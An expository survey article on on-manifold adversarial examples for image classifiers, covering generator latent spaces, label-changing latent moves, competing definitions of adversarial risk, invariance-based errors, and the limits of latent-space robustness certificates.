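# On-manifold adversarial examples and label-changing moves in generator latent spaces

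## Generators, latent codes and the labels of generated images

An on-manifold adversarial example is a realistic image that a person labels correctly and a classifier gets wrong. Researchers look for these images with a generator, a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. They change the code slightly, generate a new image, and check whether the classifier's answer has changed. But the same small change can also turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, in which case the new answer is correct. Anyone who uses a generator to attack, train or certify a classifier has to tell these cases apart.

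An image classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A neural network computes a score for every label, and f returns the label with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two research groups independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can change the label. One of the groups named the changed inputs adversarial examples.

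*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines ordinary adversarial examples, which are made in pixel space, by starting from a test image that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker may change the pixels only by a small amount in some stated norm, and succeeds if the classifier's answer changes while the true label stays the same. The true label is the class the image really shows, which for non-synthetic data means the class people see in it. Because the pixel changes are so small, researchers have mostly assumed that the true label stays the same, without asking people again. A small change to a latent code doesn't justify that assumption, because it can alter many pixels in a coordinated way.

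### From code to image and back

A generator G turns a code z into an image G(z), and f(G(z)) is the classifier's output for that image. The code is usually a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and it can be much smaller than the image. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses codes of 64 numbers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

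*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the three families of generator that matter here. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network, the generator, turns random codes into images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator to make this harder. After training, only the generator is needed, and it produces an image in one pass.

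A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a code, or more precisely a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Because of this penalty, a new code drawn from the simple distribution should decode to a plausible image.

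A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been added to real images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Earlier samplers add fresh randomness at every step, so the starting noise does not determine the final image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced a method, DDIM, that removes this randomness. Each starting noise then gives one image and can serve as z. This z has as many entries as the image, so it is not a short code.

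In a system like Stable Diffusion, which runs diffusion in the latent space of a VAE, "latent" can refer to either the VAE's code or the starting noise. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the code, while *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) changes the noise. Distances in the two spaces are not directly comparable.

Many experiments start from a real image and need a latent code for it. A VAE's encoder supplies one directly. A plain GAN has no encoder, so researchers usually train an extra network, called an inverter, to map images to codes, sometimes with a gradient search to improve the match. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) describe this approach in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*. For a deterministic diffusion model, one can run the generation steps backwards to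 get the code, as *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) does with real images before blending between them.

Inversion does not recover the code exactly. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) measures the error by drawing a starting noise, generating an image from it, inverting the image, and comparing the recovered noise with the original. This check works only for generated images, because a photograph has no original noise to compare against. An experimenter who inverts a photograph and then moves its code is therefore changing a near-copy of the photograph, while the dataset's label belongs to the photograph itself.

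### The data manifold and the generator's version of it

An image whose pixels are all chosen at random looks like static. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) note that sampling this way would, for all practical purposes, never produce a natural image. A natural image can, however, usually be deformed slightly in some ways and stay natural. Both observations fit the manifold hypothesis, according to which images of interest lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The studies of common image datasets they review all estimate a dimension orders of magnitude below the pixel count. For handwritten digits, one can picture the dimensions as properties such as slant, stroke thickness and the length of a bar.

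Pixel-space adversarial examples tend to leave this surface. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on letters they had generated themselves, so they knew the manifold exactly. The nearest point on the manifold to each adversarial image was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved more or less straight off the surface. Changes along the manifold can instead remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

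A generator's images also form a surface, but not quite the same one as the real data. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder may leave parts of the latent space unused, and the decoder's outputs there need not resemble the data at all. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives a more basic reason for the mismatch, which Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2020) turned into a theorem for continuous generators in general in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data*. The latent space is in one connected piece, so the images a continuous generator produces from it are too. If the real classes are separate from each other, some codes must give images that lie between them, and the probability of drawing such a code is greater than zero.

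Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, trained a GAN on MNIST and estimated that about 91% of its images fell within the region that real digits occupy. The estimate is based on distances to neighbouring images in a classifier's feature space, so it cannot replace human judgments. Some of the images outside the region resemble both a 0 and a 6. They come from parts of the latent space where the generator is steep, meaning that a small change in the code makes a large difference to the image. Tanielian and colleagues argue that training produces this steepness, because a generator best avoids in-between images by crossing the gap between classes quickly. If so, a small change in the code can be enough to move an image from one class to another.

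Diffusion models have the same weakness. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained one on simple pictures in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appear at most once. A small fraction of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. A model trained on photographs of hands produced hands with extra fingers. They argue that the correct denoising directions change abruptly between clusters of real images, but a network learns a smoother change. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this explanation with the finding that stronger smoothing pushed more of the model's probability into regions with no real data.

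"On-manifold" can therefore mean two things. Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example by the true data distribution, under which the original class must remain the most probable. That distribution is known only for synthetic data, and they concede that some of their own examples, including an irregular "A", are not strictly on the true manifold. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias* uses the term for images that stay within what Stable Diffusion can produce. This looser definition does little harm there, because the task is to detect generated images and every image Stable Diffusion produces is one. It would work poorly for digits, because a generator can produce an image that is a different digit or no digit at all, so an on-manifold adversarial example should be defined as a misclassified image reached by a latent move that keeps the true label.

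### One latent space for all classes, or one for each

An unconditional generator receives only z, so all classes share a single latent space, each in its own region. Moving a code far enough will take it into another class's region. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions*, for example, deliberately changes codes in its 64-dimensional MNIST space until one digit becomes another, to show what a classifier responds to.

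A class-conditional generator G(z, y) also receives the class y. Luzi and colleagues describe a common design that takes y as an extra input alongside z. This in effect shifts the first layer by a class-specific amount, while all classes share the rest of the network. Song, Shu and colleagues train an auxiliary classifier alongside the generator and penalise images that this classifier does not assign to y. Stutz and colleagues train a separate generator for each class, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) also uses separate generators in its definition of robustness.

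Conditioning removes most of the borders from the latent space. For example, a generator trained only on 7s has no region for 1s. But conditioning does not remove the problem. Tanielian and colleagues found stray images within single classes of a large class-conditional GAN, such as "bubble", whose real photographs vary a great deal. And if some people write 7s that look like 1s, a faithful generator of 7s has to produce those too.

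### Three labels for one picture

A generated image can have three labels, which studies often treat as one. The requested class is the label y given to the generator. The starting class is the label of the image from which the move began. The class people see is the one they name when shown the result. For natural images this is the true label, and the other two are proxies for it.

How a study labels generated images depends largely on where its latent codes come from. Buzhinsky and colleagues distinguish between drawing a new code and encoding a real image. In both cases, they use one generator per class and count the classifier as correct when it returns that generator's class. Stutz and colleagues keep the label of the starting image, and rely on class-specific generators and a limit on the size of the move to keep that label valid. *Latent Transfer Attack* also keeps the starting label,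 but its VAE receives no class input, so the generator does not constrain the image to that label. When a new code is drawn for an unconditional generator, there is neither a requested class nor a dataset label, so a person or another classifier has to label the image.

Song, Shu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if crowd workers see the requested class in the image. They also show failures, including an image that was requested as a 0 but that the workers labeled differently. If they had relied on the requested class alone, they would have counted that image as a classifier error. Stand-ins for human labels, such as the requested class, are easy to obtain and probably right for most codes. They are least reliable near the edge of a class, where searches for misclassified images tend to end up.

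### A 7 that slides into a 1

Take a code whose image is a clear handwritten 7, and move it in a straight line towards a code for a 1. Along such paths pictures usually change by degrees; *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) notes that researchers often treat this smoothness as a sign of a good generator. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) describes attributes that gradually appear or disappear along the way. Here the attribute is the bar at the top of the 7. The example is made up, but these are the cases that can arise:

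| The picture | People see | Classifier's answer | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar tilts a little | 7 | 7 | Harmless |
| The bar is shorter | 7 | 1 | Classifier error (an on-manifold adversarial example) |
| The bar is almost gone | 1 | 1 | Label-changing, and the classifier is right |
| The bar is almost gone | 1 | 7 | Label-changing, and the classifier is wrong |

A program that records only the classifier's answers cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because the answer changes from 7 to 1 in both. It detects nothing in the fourth row, where the answer stays the same. The requested class and the starting class do not help. If the generator's requested class was 7 throughout, both labels are 7 in every row, and judging the classifier by them would mark the third row as an error and the fourth as correct. People will also disagree about some pictures between the second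 row and the third.

The choice of digits matters too. Luzi and colleagues single out 7 and 1 as the MNIST classes that are not separate, because some images from the two look alike, but Tanielian and colleagues offer MNIST digits as a likely case of separate classes. If Luzi and colleagues are right, the whole slide between the two digits can pass through handwriting that real people produce, and staying on the manifold, even the true one, would not keep the label from changing.

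*Verification of Neural Networks* gives some reason to hope that very small moves are harmless. It reports a random walk in which small random changes to the code mostly gave similar pictures from one step to the next. But random steps can miss the worst case, and a certificate has to hold for every code in its region. That region is usually a latent ball, the set of all codes z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r, for a stated norm and radius r.

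A latent-ball certificate is a proof that the classifier's label f(G(z′)) is the same for every code z′ in the ball, but it does not show that the label is correct.

Brau and colleagues make the same point about certificates in general, that if the classifier is wrong at the centre, the proof guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the certified region. When the region is defined by a generator, the guarantee also depends on the quality of the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which builds formal specifications from generative models, accepts that such a specification is only as good as the model, and proposes that people check which variations the model has captured. For the 7, that would mean checking whether the ball includes pictures in which the bar is almost gone.

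## When a correct certificate enforces a wrong answer

Suppose a latent ball around a clear 7 also contains codes whose images people read as a 1. A certificate that the classifier answers 7 throughout this ball then also proves that it misclassifies the 1s, even if nobody has found one of those images. Whether a certificate is desirable therefore depends on where the true label changes, which the most widely used definitions of robustness don't take into account.

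### Three definitions of adversarial risk

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the existing definitions of adversarial risk by what they compare the classifier's answer with. Here x is an input, x′ is any input within distance r of x, f is the classifier and c is the true label. Under each definition, the risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one x′ that counts as a failure.

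| Risk | x′ is a failure if | What one must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The classifier |
| Corrupted-instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The classifier and the label of x |
| Error-region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The classifier and the true label throughout the ball |

Only the error-region definition guarantees that every failure is a misclassified input. The corrupted-instance risk equals the error-region risk if the true label never changes within distance r, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. The prediction-change risk also equals the error-region risk if truth proximity holds and the classifier is right about every original input. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, accept that the definitions agree in various natural settings, such as image classification. But it is uncertain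 whether truth proximity holds for latent moves.

Without it, the definitions can give completely different risks. A perfect classifier, with f = c everywhere, has an error-region risk of zero but may have a high risk under the other two definitions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. The inputs are strings of bits, and the true label indicates whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so a perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 100% at every radius of one bit or more.

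A bad classifier can also look robust. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that return "yes" when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits, and the classifier has learned a rule with the same 5 and 95 others. On a random string the classifier almost certainly returns "no", and by their formula it takes about 50 flips on average to change that, so the classifier is very robust by the prediction-change definition. But about 2.5 flips on average are enough to make the true answer "yes", and the classifier still returns "no" after those flips.

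In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022), Gourdeau and colleagues call the error-region risk "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball". The corrupted-instance definition rewards constancy. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that when the ball grows to cover the whole input space, a constant function minimises the corrupted-instance risk, while the true labelling minimises the error-region risk. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends choosing the constant version when there is a wide gap between classes and the exact version when many inputs lie near a boundary.

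In practice the constant version dominates, because it needs only the label already in the dataset. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still defines robust accuracy, the standard score in this field, as the share of test images for which the classifier returns the original label across the whole ball. A latent-ball certificate likewise rules out prediction-change failures around one code. If the classifier is also right about the image at the centre, the certificate rules out corrupted-instance failures there too. Ruling out error-region failures requires knowing the true label throughout the ball, which no analysis of the classifier and generator alone can provide.

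### Leaving label-changing moves out of the count

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a definition that does not penalise a classifier for following the truth. They compare f with a base classifier g, which for pictures is human vision. A move δ is adversarial only if

- it is small, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- the classifier starts out right, f(x) = g(x);
- the move keeps the true label, g(x + δ) = g(x);
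- the classifier's answer is now wrong, f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

Their adversarial risk is the fraction of inputs for which such a move exists. An on-manifold adversarial example is defined by the same kind of move, made on a latent code instead of an input.

Several papers had argued that a classifier must give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust. Requiring the move to keep the label removes this conflict. Suggala and colleagues consider training that minimises the ordinary error plus λ times the adversarial risk. Suppose g is Bayes optimal, meaning that it picks the most probable label for every input, so no classifier makes fewer errors. Under their definition of adversarial risk, the trained classifier is then also Bayes optimal, whatever the value of λ.

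With the old definition, this holds only if the probability of drawing an input within ε of a differently labelled one is zero. If no Bayes optimal classifier meets this margin condition, training with a large enough λ produces a classifier that is less accurate than a Bayes optimal one. An experiment tested this on points drawn from two squares separated by a gap of width 2, so that a boundary down the middle has a margin of 1. The labels were noisy enough that even the best classifier was wrong 30% of the time. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points kept an error of 30% for every ε up to 1. For larger ε, the error could rise if λ was large.

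The new definition still misses the opposite error, where the true label changes within the ball but the classifier's label does not. If the classifier is correct at x and gives the same label throughout the ball, no move from x counts as adversarial. These mistakes add only to the ordinary error, in proportion to how often the misclassified inputs occur in the data.

### Invariance as a failure

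*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* named this opposite kind of error. It argues that deep networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and not sensitive enough to changes that do. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into two definitions in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The definitions assume an oracle O that returns the true label of any image, or ⊥ for an image that nobody could label, such as a scribble in a digit task. In practice, the oracle is a group of people.

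Both definitions start from an image x that f classifies correctly, and allow moves up to size ε. A *sensitivity* adversarial example is an x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x), assuming the oracle's label is unchanged. An *invariance* adversarial example is an x* with f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥, so the image now clearly shows something else but f still gives it the original label. This definition also needs the size limit, because without it any ordinary test image of an 8 that a classifier mistakes for a 3 would be an invariance example for every correctly classified 3.

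They also define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation,

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither O(x) nor ⊥ }.

A classifier whose answer is constant out to a radius beyond ε*(x) has an invariance example inside that radius.

A classifier can be too sensitive to some changes and too insensitive to others. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of the same work, gives an example with two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. It measures the point's length but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it is still right on nearly 100% of the test data. An attacker can shift more of an outer point's length into the ignored coordinates, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier's answer becomes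 "inner". The attacker can also add length to an inner point in the ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, and the answer is still "inner". Each attack works from one sphere only, so a tester who tried only sensitivity attacks, like the first, would conclude that the inner sphere was safe.

### The condition a certificate has to meet

Let t(z) be the true label of the generated image G(z), and assume for now that every image has one. Let d(z) be the distance from z to the true boundary, which is the length of the shortest latent move that changes the true label. It is the latent-space counterpart of ε*(x). Now suppose a certificate guarantees the answer k throughout the latent ball of radius r around z.

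If d(z) > r, every code in the ball has the true label t(z). The classifier is then right about all of them if k = t(z), and wrong about all of them otherwise.

If d(z) ≤ r, the ball contains a code z* with t(z*) ≠ t(z). The classifier returns k at both z and z*, so if it is right at z, it is wrong at z*.

So a certificate at z with radius r can agree with the true labels throughout the ball only if d(z) > r. If d(z) ≤ r, even a perfect classifier cannot be certified at that radius, because its answer at z* differs from its answer at z. The statement to be proved is then false, and no sound method can prove it. This applies to every certification algorithm, since the argument depends only on what a certificate guarantees.

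Images that nobody can label complicate this a little. If d(z) ignores them, as ε*(x) does, a ball that passes the test may still contain scribbles, for which the certified answer is neither right nor wrong. Such images can also separate the classes. A single correct certificate requires the nearest image of another class to be more than r away. But for a classifier to have correct certificates at every labelable code, balls of radius r around codes of different classes must not overlap, so the classes must be more than 2r apart. Gourdeau and colleagues state the same requirement for bit strings, where the two classes must not intersect after each is expanded by the radius.

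This condition is hard to satisfy in a generator's latent space because the space has no gaps. If two classes share the space and every image can be labeled, the classes meet at a boundary, and even a perfect classifier cannot be certified at codes within r of it. Reducing r makes these codes rarer but does not eliminate them.

### A one-dimensional example

Let the latent code z be a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, let the true label be the sign of z, and let r = 0.5. Then d(z) = |z|, so a perfect classifier can have a certificate only where |z| > 0.5. It cannot be certified on the remaining codes, which have probability 2Φ(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.383, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

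Suppose another classifier correctly outputs "positive" at z = 0.2 and has a certificate there. The certified ball runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the classifier also outputs "positive" for the codes from −0.3 to 0, where that answer is wrong. These codes make up 30% of the ball's length and about 12% of the generator's samples.

Which classifier looks best depends on the choice of risk. The table compares the perfect classifier with one that switches from negative to positive at −0.5 and one that always answers "positive".

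| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction-change risk | Corrupted-instance risk | Error-region risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (switches at 0) | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Switches at −0.5 | 19.1% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 53.3% |
| Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% | 69.1% |

The classifier that switches at −0.5 has lower corrupted-instance risk than the perfect one, although it misclassifies about a fifth of the codes. Codes within 0.5 of the switching point have no certificate, and moving the switch away from 0 moves this band out of the middle of the normal distribution, where codes are most common. Training a classifier for certified accuracy at this radius would therefore reward moving the boundary to the wrong place, as the theorem of Suggala and colleagues on the margin condition suggests.

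Adding dimensions would not change these figures if only one dimension affected the label, because the distance to the boundary would still be |z| in that dimension. Adding classes usually does change them, because each class then has a smaller share of the space and more codes lie near a boundary.

The same effect limits certified accuracy on photographs. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) calculated a ceiling on the share of images for which any classifier could be both correct and constant over a ball of pixel changes. Part of the ceiling comes from images whose label is uncertain, such as an animal seen from behind that could be a cat or a dog. The rest comes from inputs near a boundary between classes. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they put the ceiling at 67.49%. The best certified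 result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The exact ceiling depends on an estimate of how the images are distributed, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun treat the ceiling as accuracy that must be given up for robustness. The part that comes from boundaries is better described as a product of how robustness is defined, because a perfect classifier has no such loss under the error-region risk.

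### Certified digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues showed that real certificates break the condition. They worked in pixel space with MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to be robust over large balls. They limited either the number of pixels that could change or the largest change to any single pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

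To turn a digit into another with as small a change as possible, the algorithm first collects the training images of other classes. It rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, shears them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%, on the assumption that people will still see each image as the same digit. It then picks the result closest to the original digit.

When the number of changed pixels is limited, the algorithm groups the pixels that differ into clusters and tries copying only some of the clusters. For instance, adding one stroke may be enough to turn a 3 into an 8, without the other differences. A class-conditional GAN scores the candidates by how plausible they are as digits, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. In the earlier report by Jacobsen and colleagues, the average was 25.9 pixels out of 784. When the change per pixel is limited,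 the algorithm blends the original towards a chosen target, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and stops each pixel at the limit.

The algorithm made 100 images of each kind. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Neither method used a classifier. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label other than the original.

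| Allowed change | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| A small number of pixels | Algorithm | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Algorithm | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Algorithm | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

All participants gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The counts behind the 55% figure are inconsistent. Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 of the modified images got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no consensus, which adds up to 107 rather than 100.

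The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the result depends on the search method. When the algorithm finds no other digit inside the ball, there may well still be one. The hand-made images are the better guide to how many balls contain a second class, and at radius 0.4, 88% of the balls did. If those 50 digits are typical, a perfect classifier could have a certificate at that radius on only about 12% of test images.

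Huan Zhang and colleagues trained a network that provably gives the correct test label on 87% of the MNIST test images under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on 100 images that their algorithm had altered at radius 0.4, including those where it failed to change the label people gave. The network's answer matched the *original* label on 96% of these images and the label people gave on 63%. The introduction to their paper gives 60% for what appears to be the same test, without explaining the difference. Either number fits the other results, because people gave a new label to 37 of the 100 images, so a network that almost never departs from the original label should agree with them on roughly the other 63. On the 50 hand-made images, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

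The proof has no known flaw, but it guarantees that the network gives these images their original label, which is now wrong for many of them. Finding these errors did not require a search for weaknesses in the network, because whenever people read the altered version of a certified digit differently, the network was bound to get it wrong.

Networks without a certificate also made these errors. On the images with a new label, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of those with few changed pixels, 33% at radius 0.3 and 51% at radius 0.4. A network given adversarial training at radius 0.3, which means training on the worst pixel changes an attack could find, agreed with people on 56%, 0% and 16%. These are small samples, but *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in another network.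 Adversarial training at radius 0.3 lowered that network's agreement with people on the hand-made images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary test digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, so the usual test showed little sign of the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues think the data explains this. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the altered images might never appear in the dataset, however large it was. A network can then rely on features that predict the class in MNIST but have little to do with it elsewhere. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and small pixel changes barely affect it. A generator, by contrast, produces in-between images, and a latent ball may contain many of them.

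Rauter and colleagues also tested whether human labels are necessary. They had ten people label 500 images from Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and kept the most common answer for each image. After they retrained their ordinary network on these images and labels, its accuracy on normal digits was 95.0%. When they instead used 500 images with labels assigned by the algorithm, accuracy fell to 7.9%. The algorithm is designed to change an image's class, but one cannot assume that it has done so.

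A radius of 0.4 is large, but attacks can also change what an image shows at the standard radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined this radius. Its best classifier had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same label as the classifier, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else.

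That is about 280 images, or nearly 3% of the test set, that were scored as errors although the classifier agreed with people. The percentage is rough because the labellers were few and close to the project. The study also could not find invariance failures, because it covered only images where the classifier's answer differed from the original label. It assumed that people would agree with the classifier on the other 7,371.

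### Can a better distance solve the problem?

Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to the original photograph that changed it by the same pixel distance but was invisible. No radius can be right for both changes, because a classifier that is constant over a ball large enough to cover the noise must also give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch. An obvious remedy is to use a distance that matches human judgment, and latent distance is a natural candidate.

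Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image x is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of a different class. They proved in a lemma that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

To prove one direction, suppose we have an aligned distance and one labelled image from each class. We can classify a new image by giving it the label of the closest labelled image. This is always right, because the image from its own class must be closer than all the others. For the other direction, suppose we have a perfect classifier. We get an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

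The lemma is hardly needed to show that latent distance is not aligned. In the example with the sign of z, the code 0.2 is closer to −0.1, which has a different label, than to 3, which has the same label. The same thing happens near any boundary, so ordinary distance between codes is not aligned even when the code determines the label perfectly. With a class-conditional generator, one could instead set the distance between two images to 0 if they come from the same requested class y and to 1 otherwise. This is the distance from the proof, with the generator in place of the classifier, and it is aligned only if the generator always produces an image of the requested class. Using it on a photograph also requires knowing the photograph's class, which is the original classification problem.

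Alignment concerns every pair of images, however, while a certificate at z requires only r < d(z) for that one code. In the example, 61.7% of codes meet this condition at r = 0.5, although the distance is misaligned. The lemma therefore leaves room for correct certificates in latent space, but it makes it unlikely that someone will find a single distance and radius that suit every image without also solving the classification task.

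The radius can also vary from code to code. Knowing d(z) exactly for every code would again amount to having a perfect classifier, because d(z) shrinks to zero at the boundary. The zeros would locate the whole boundary, and one label per region would then be enough to classify every code. But a certificate needs only a cautious lower bound on d(z). For example, we can be confident that a bold, upright 7 will still be a 7 after a very short latent move, without having decided whether some borderline scrawl is a 7 or a 1.

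## How published latent-space certificates fix the region and the label

The main published latent-space certificates cover a chosen set of latent codes and require one answer on all of it. The reason given for thinking this answer is right throughout the set is usually informal. These certificates don't compute a lower bound on the distance to the true boundary, though a cautious one would be enough to pick a safe radius.

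### Two networks verified as one

These methods all feed the output of the generator G into the classifier f, which gives a single network h(z) = f(G(z)) that takes a latent code and returns a label. *Verification of Neural Networks* describes this as simple rewiring. Verification software can handle h without special treatment because h is an ordinary neural network.

The user gives the verifier the weights of h, a region R of latent codes and a required answer k. The verifier then tries to prove that h(z) = k for every z in R. A common method starts from R and computes, for each layer in turn, a set that contains every possible output of that layer. If every point in the last set gives the answer k, the statement is proved. These sets are usually larger than necessary, so the verifier may fail to prove a true statement. A sound verifier never reports a false statement as proved.

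Soundness means only that if the verifier proves the statement the user entered, that statement is true. The joined network produces the image at a middle layer, but the verifier treats the label k as a constant and doesn't compare the image with what people would see. If a user mistakenly enters 1 for a latent ball that generates only clear 7s, and the classifier labels them all 1, a sound verifier can still prove the statement.

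*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* gives a rule for proving that h sends R to the right answers. It is enough to find a set of images Y such that G sends all of R into Y and f gives the right answer on all of Y. Verifiers calculate a suitable Y from the weights. To certify correctness, Y would have to contain only images that people read as a 7, and nobody has a formula for such images that covers everything a generator can produce. So the designers argue for the label in other ways.

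### What each method covers and requires

The regions range from short lines to polytopes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCERT, which certifies a classifier along a single direction in latent space, such as one that rotates a digit. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator that has learned a type of change, such as fog, and certifies a ball of its latent codes. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) applies latent-space certification to networks that steer a car from camera images.

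| Work | Codes covered | Required answer | Reason to expect a constant true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification of Neural Networks* | Ball around a random code | The generator's class | Each generator draws one class, and people recognised most of its images |
| Buzhinsky and colleagues | Ball around a shrunken code | The generator's class | Each generator draws one class, and the moves are likely under a noise model |
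| *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* | Line between two codes | The detector's own answer at one end | The change should not affect the attribute |
| Yuan and colleagues | Line in one direction from an image's code | The classifier's answer on the original image | Only one property of the image should change |
| Wu and colleagues | Ball of codes for changes to one image | The original image's label | The generator learned from changes assumed to keep the class |
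| Parameshwaran and Wang | Polytope of codes with similar actions | A range of actions | Mixtures of these codes should call for similar actions |

The first two works define what a certificate would have to prove, but their experiments use sampling and attacks, for reasons of cost.

### Certificates along a line

A line segment is a convenient region because a verifier can follow it exactly through many networks. These networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network maps a straight segment to a chain of straight pieces, so the verifier only has to track the endpoints of those pieces.

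A generator can split a segment into more pieces than a computer can store. The verifier in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* therefore replaces some runs of short pieces with boxes that contain them. Each piece or box has a weight, the share of the original segment it came from. Adding the weights of the pieces and boxes that certainly get the required answer gives a lower bound on the share of the segment with that answer. Also adding the weights of those that might get it gives an upper bound. In the worked example, a box of weight 0.6 lies entirely on the correct side of the boundary, but a piece of weight 0.4 crosses it, so the lower bound is 0.6. The method proves these bounds, whereas sampling can give them only with a stated confidence. A deterministic version proves the answer for the entire segment.

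The experiments used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The images were 64 × 64 pixels, and the codes had 32 or 64 numbers. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the method bounded the average share of the segment on which the detector's answer stayed the same. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002, and each calculation took under 30 seconds.

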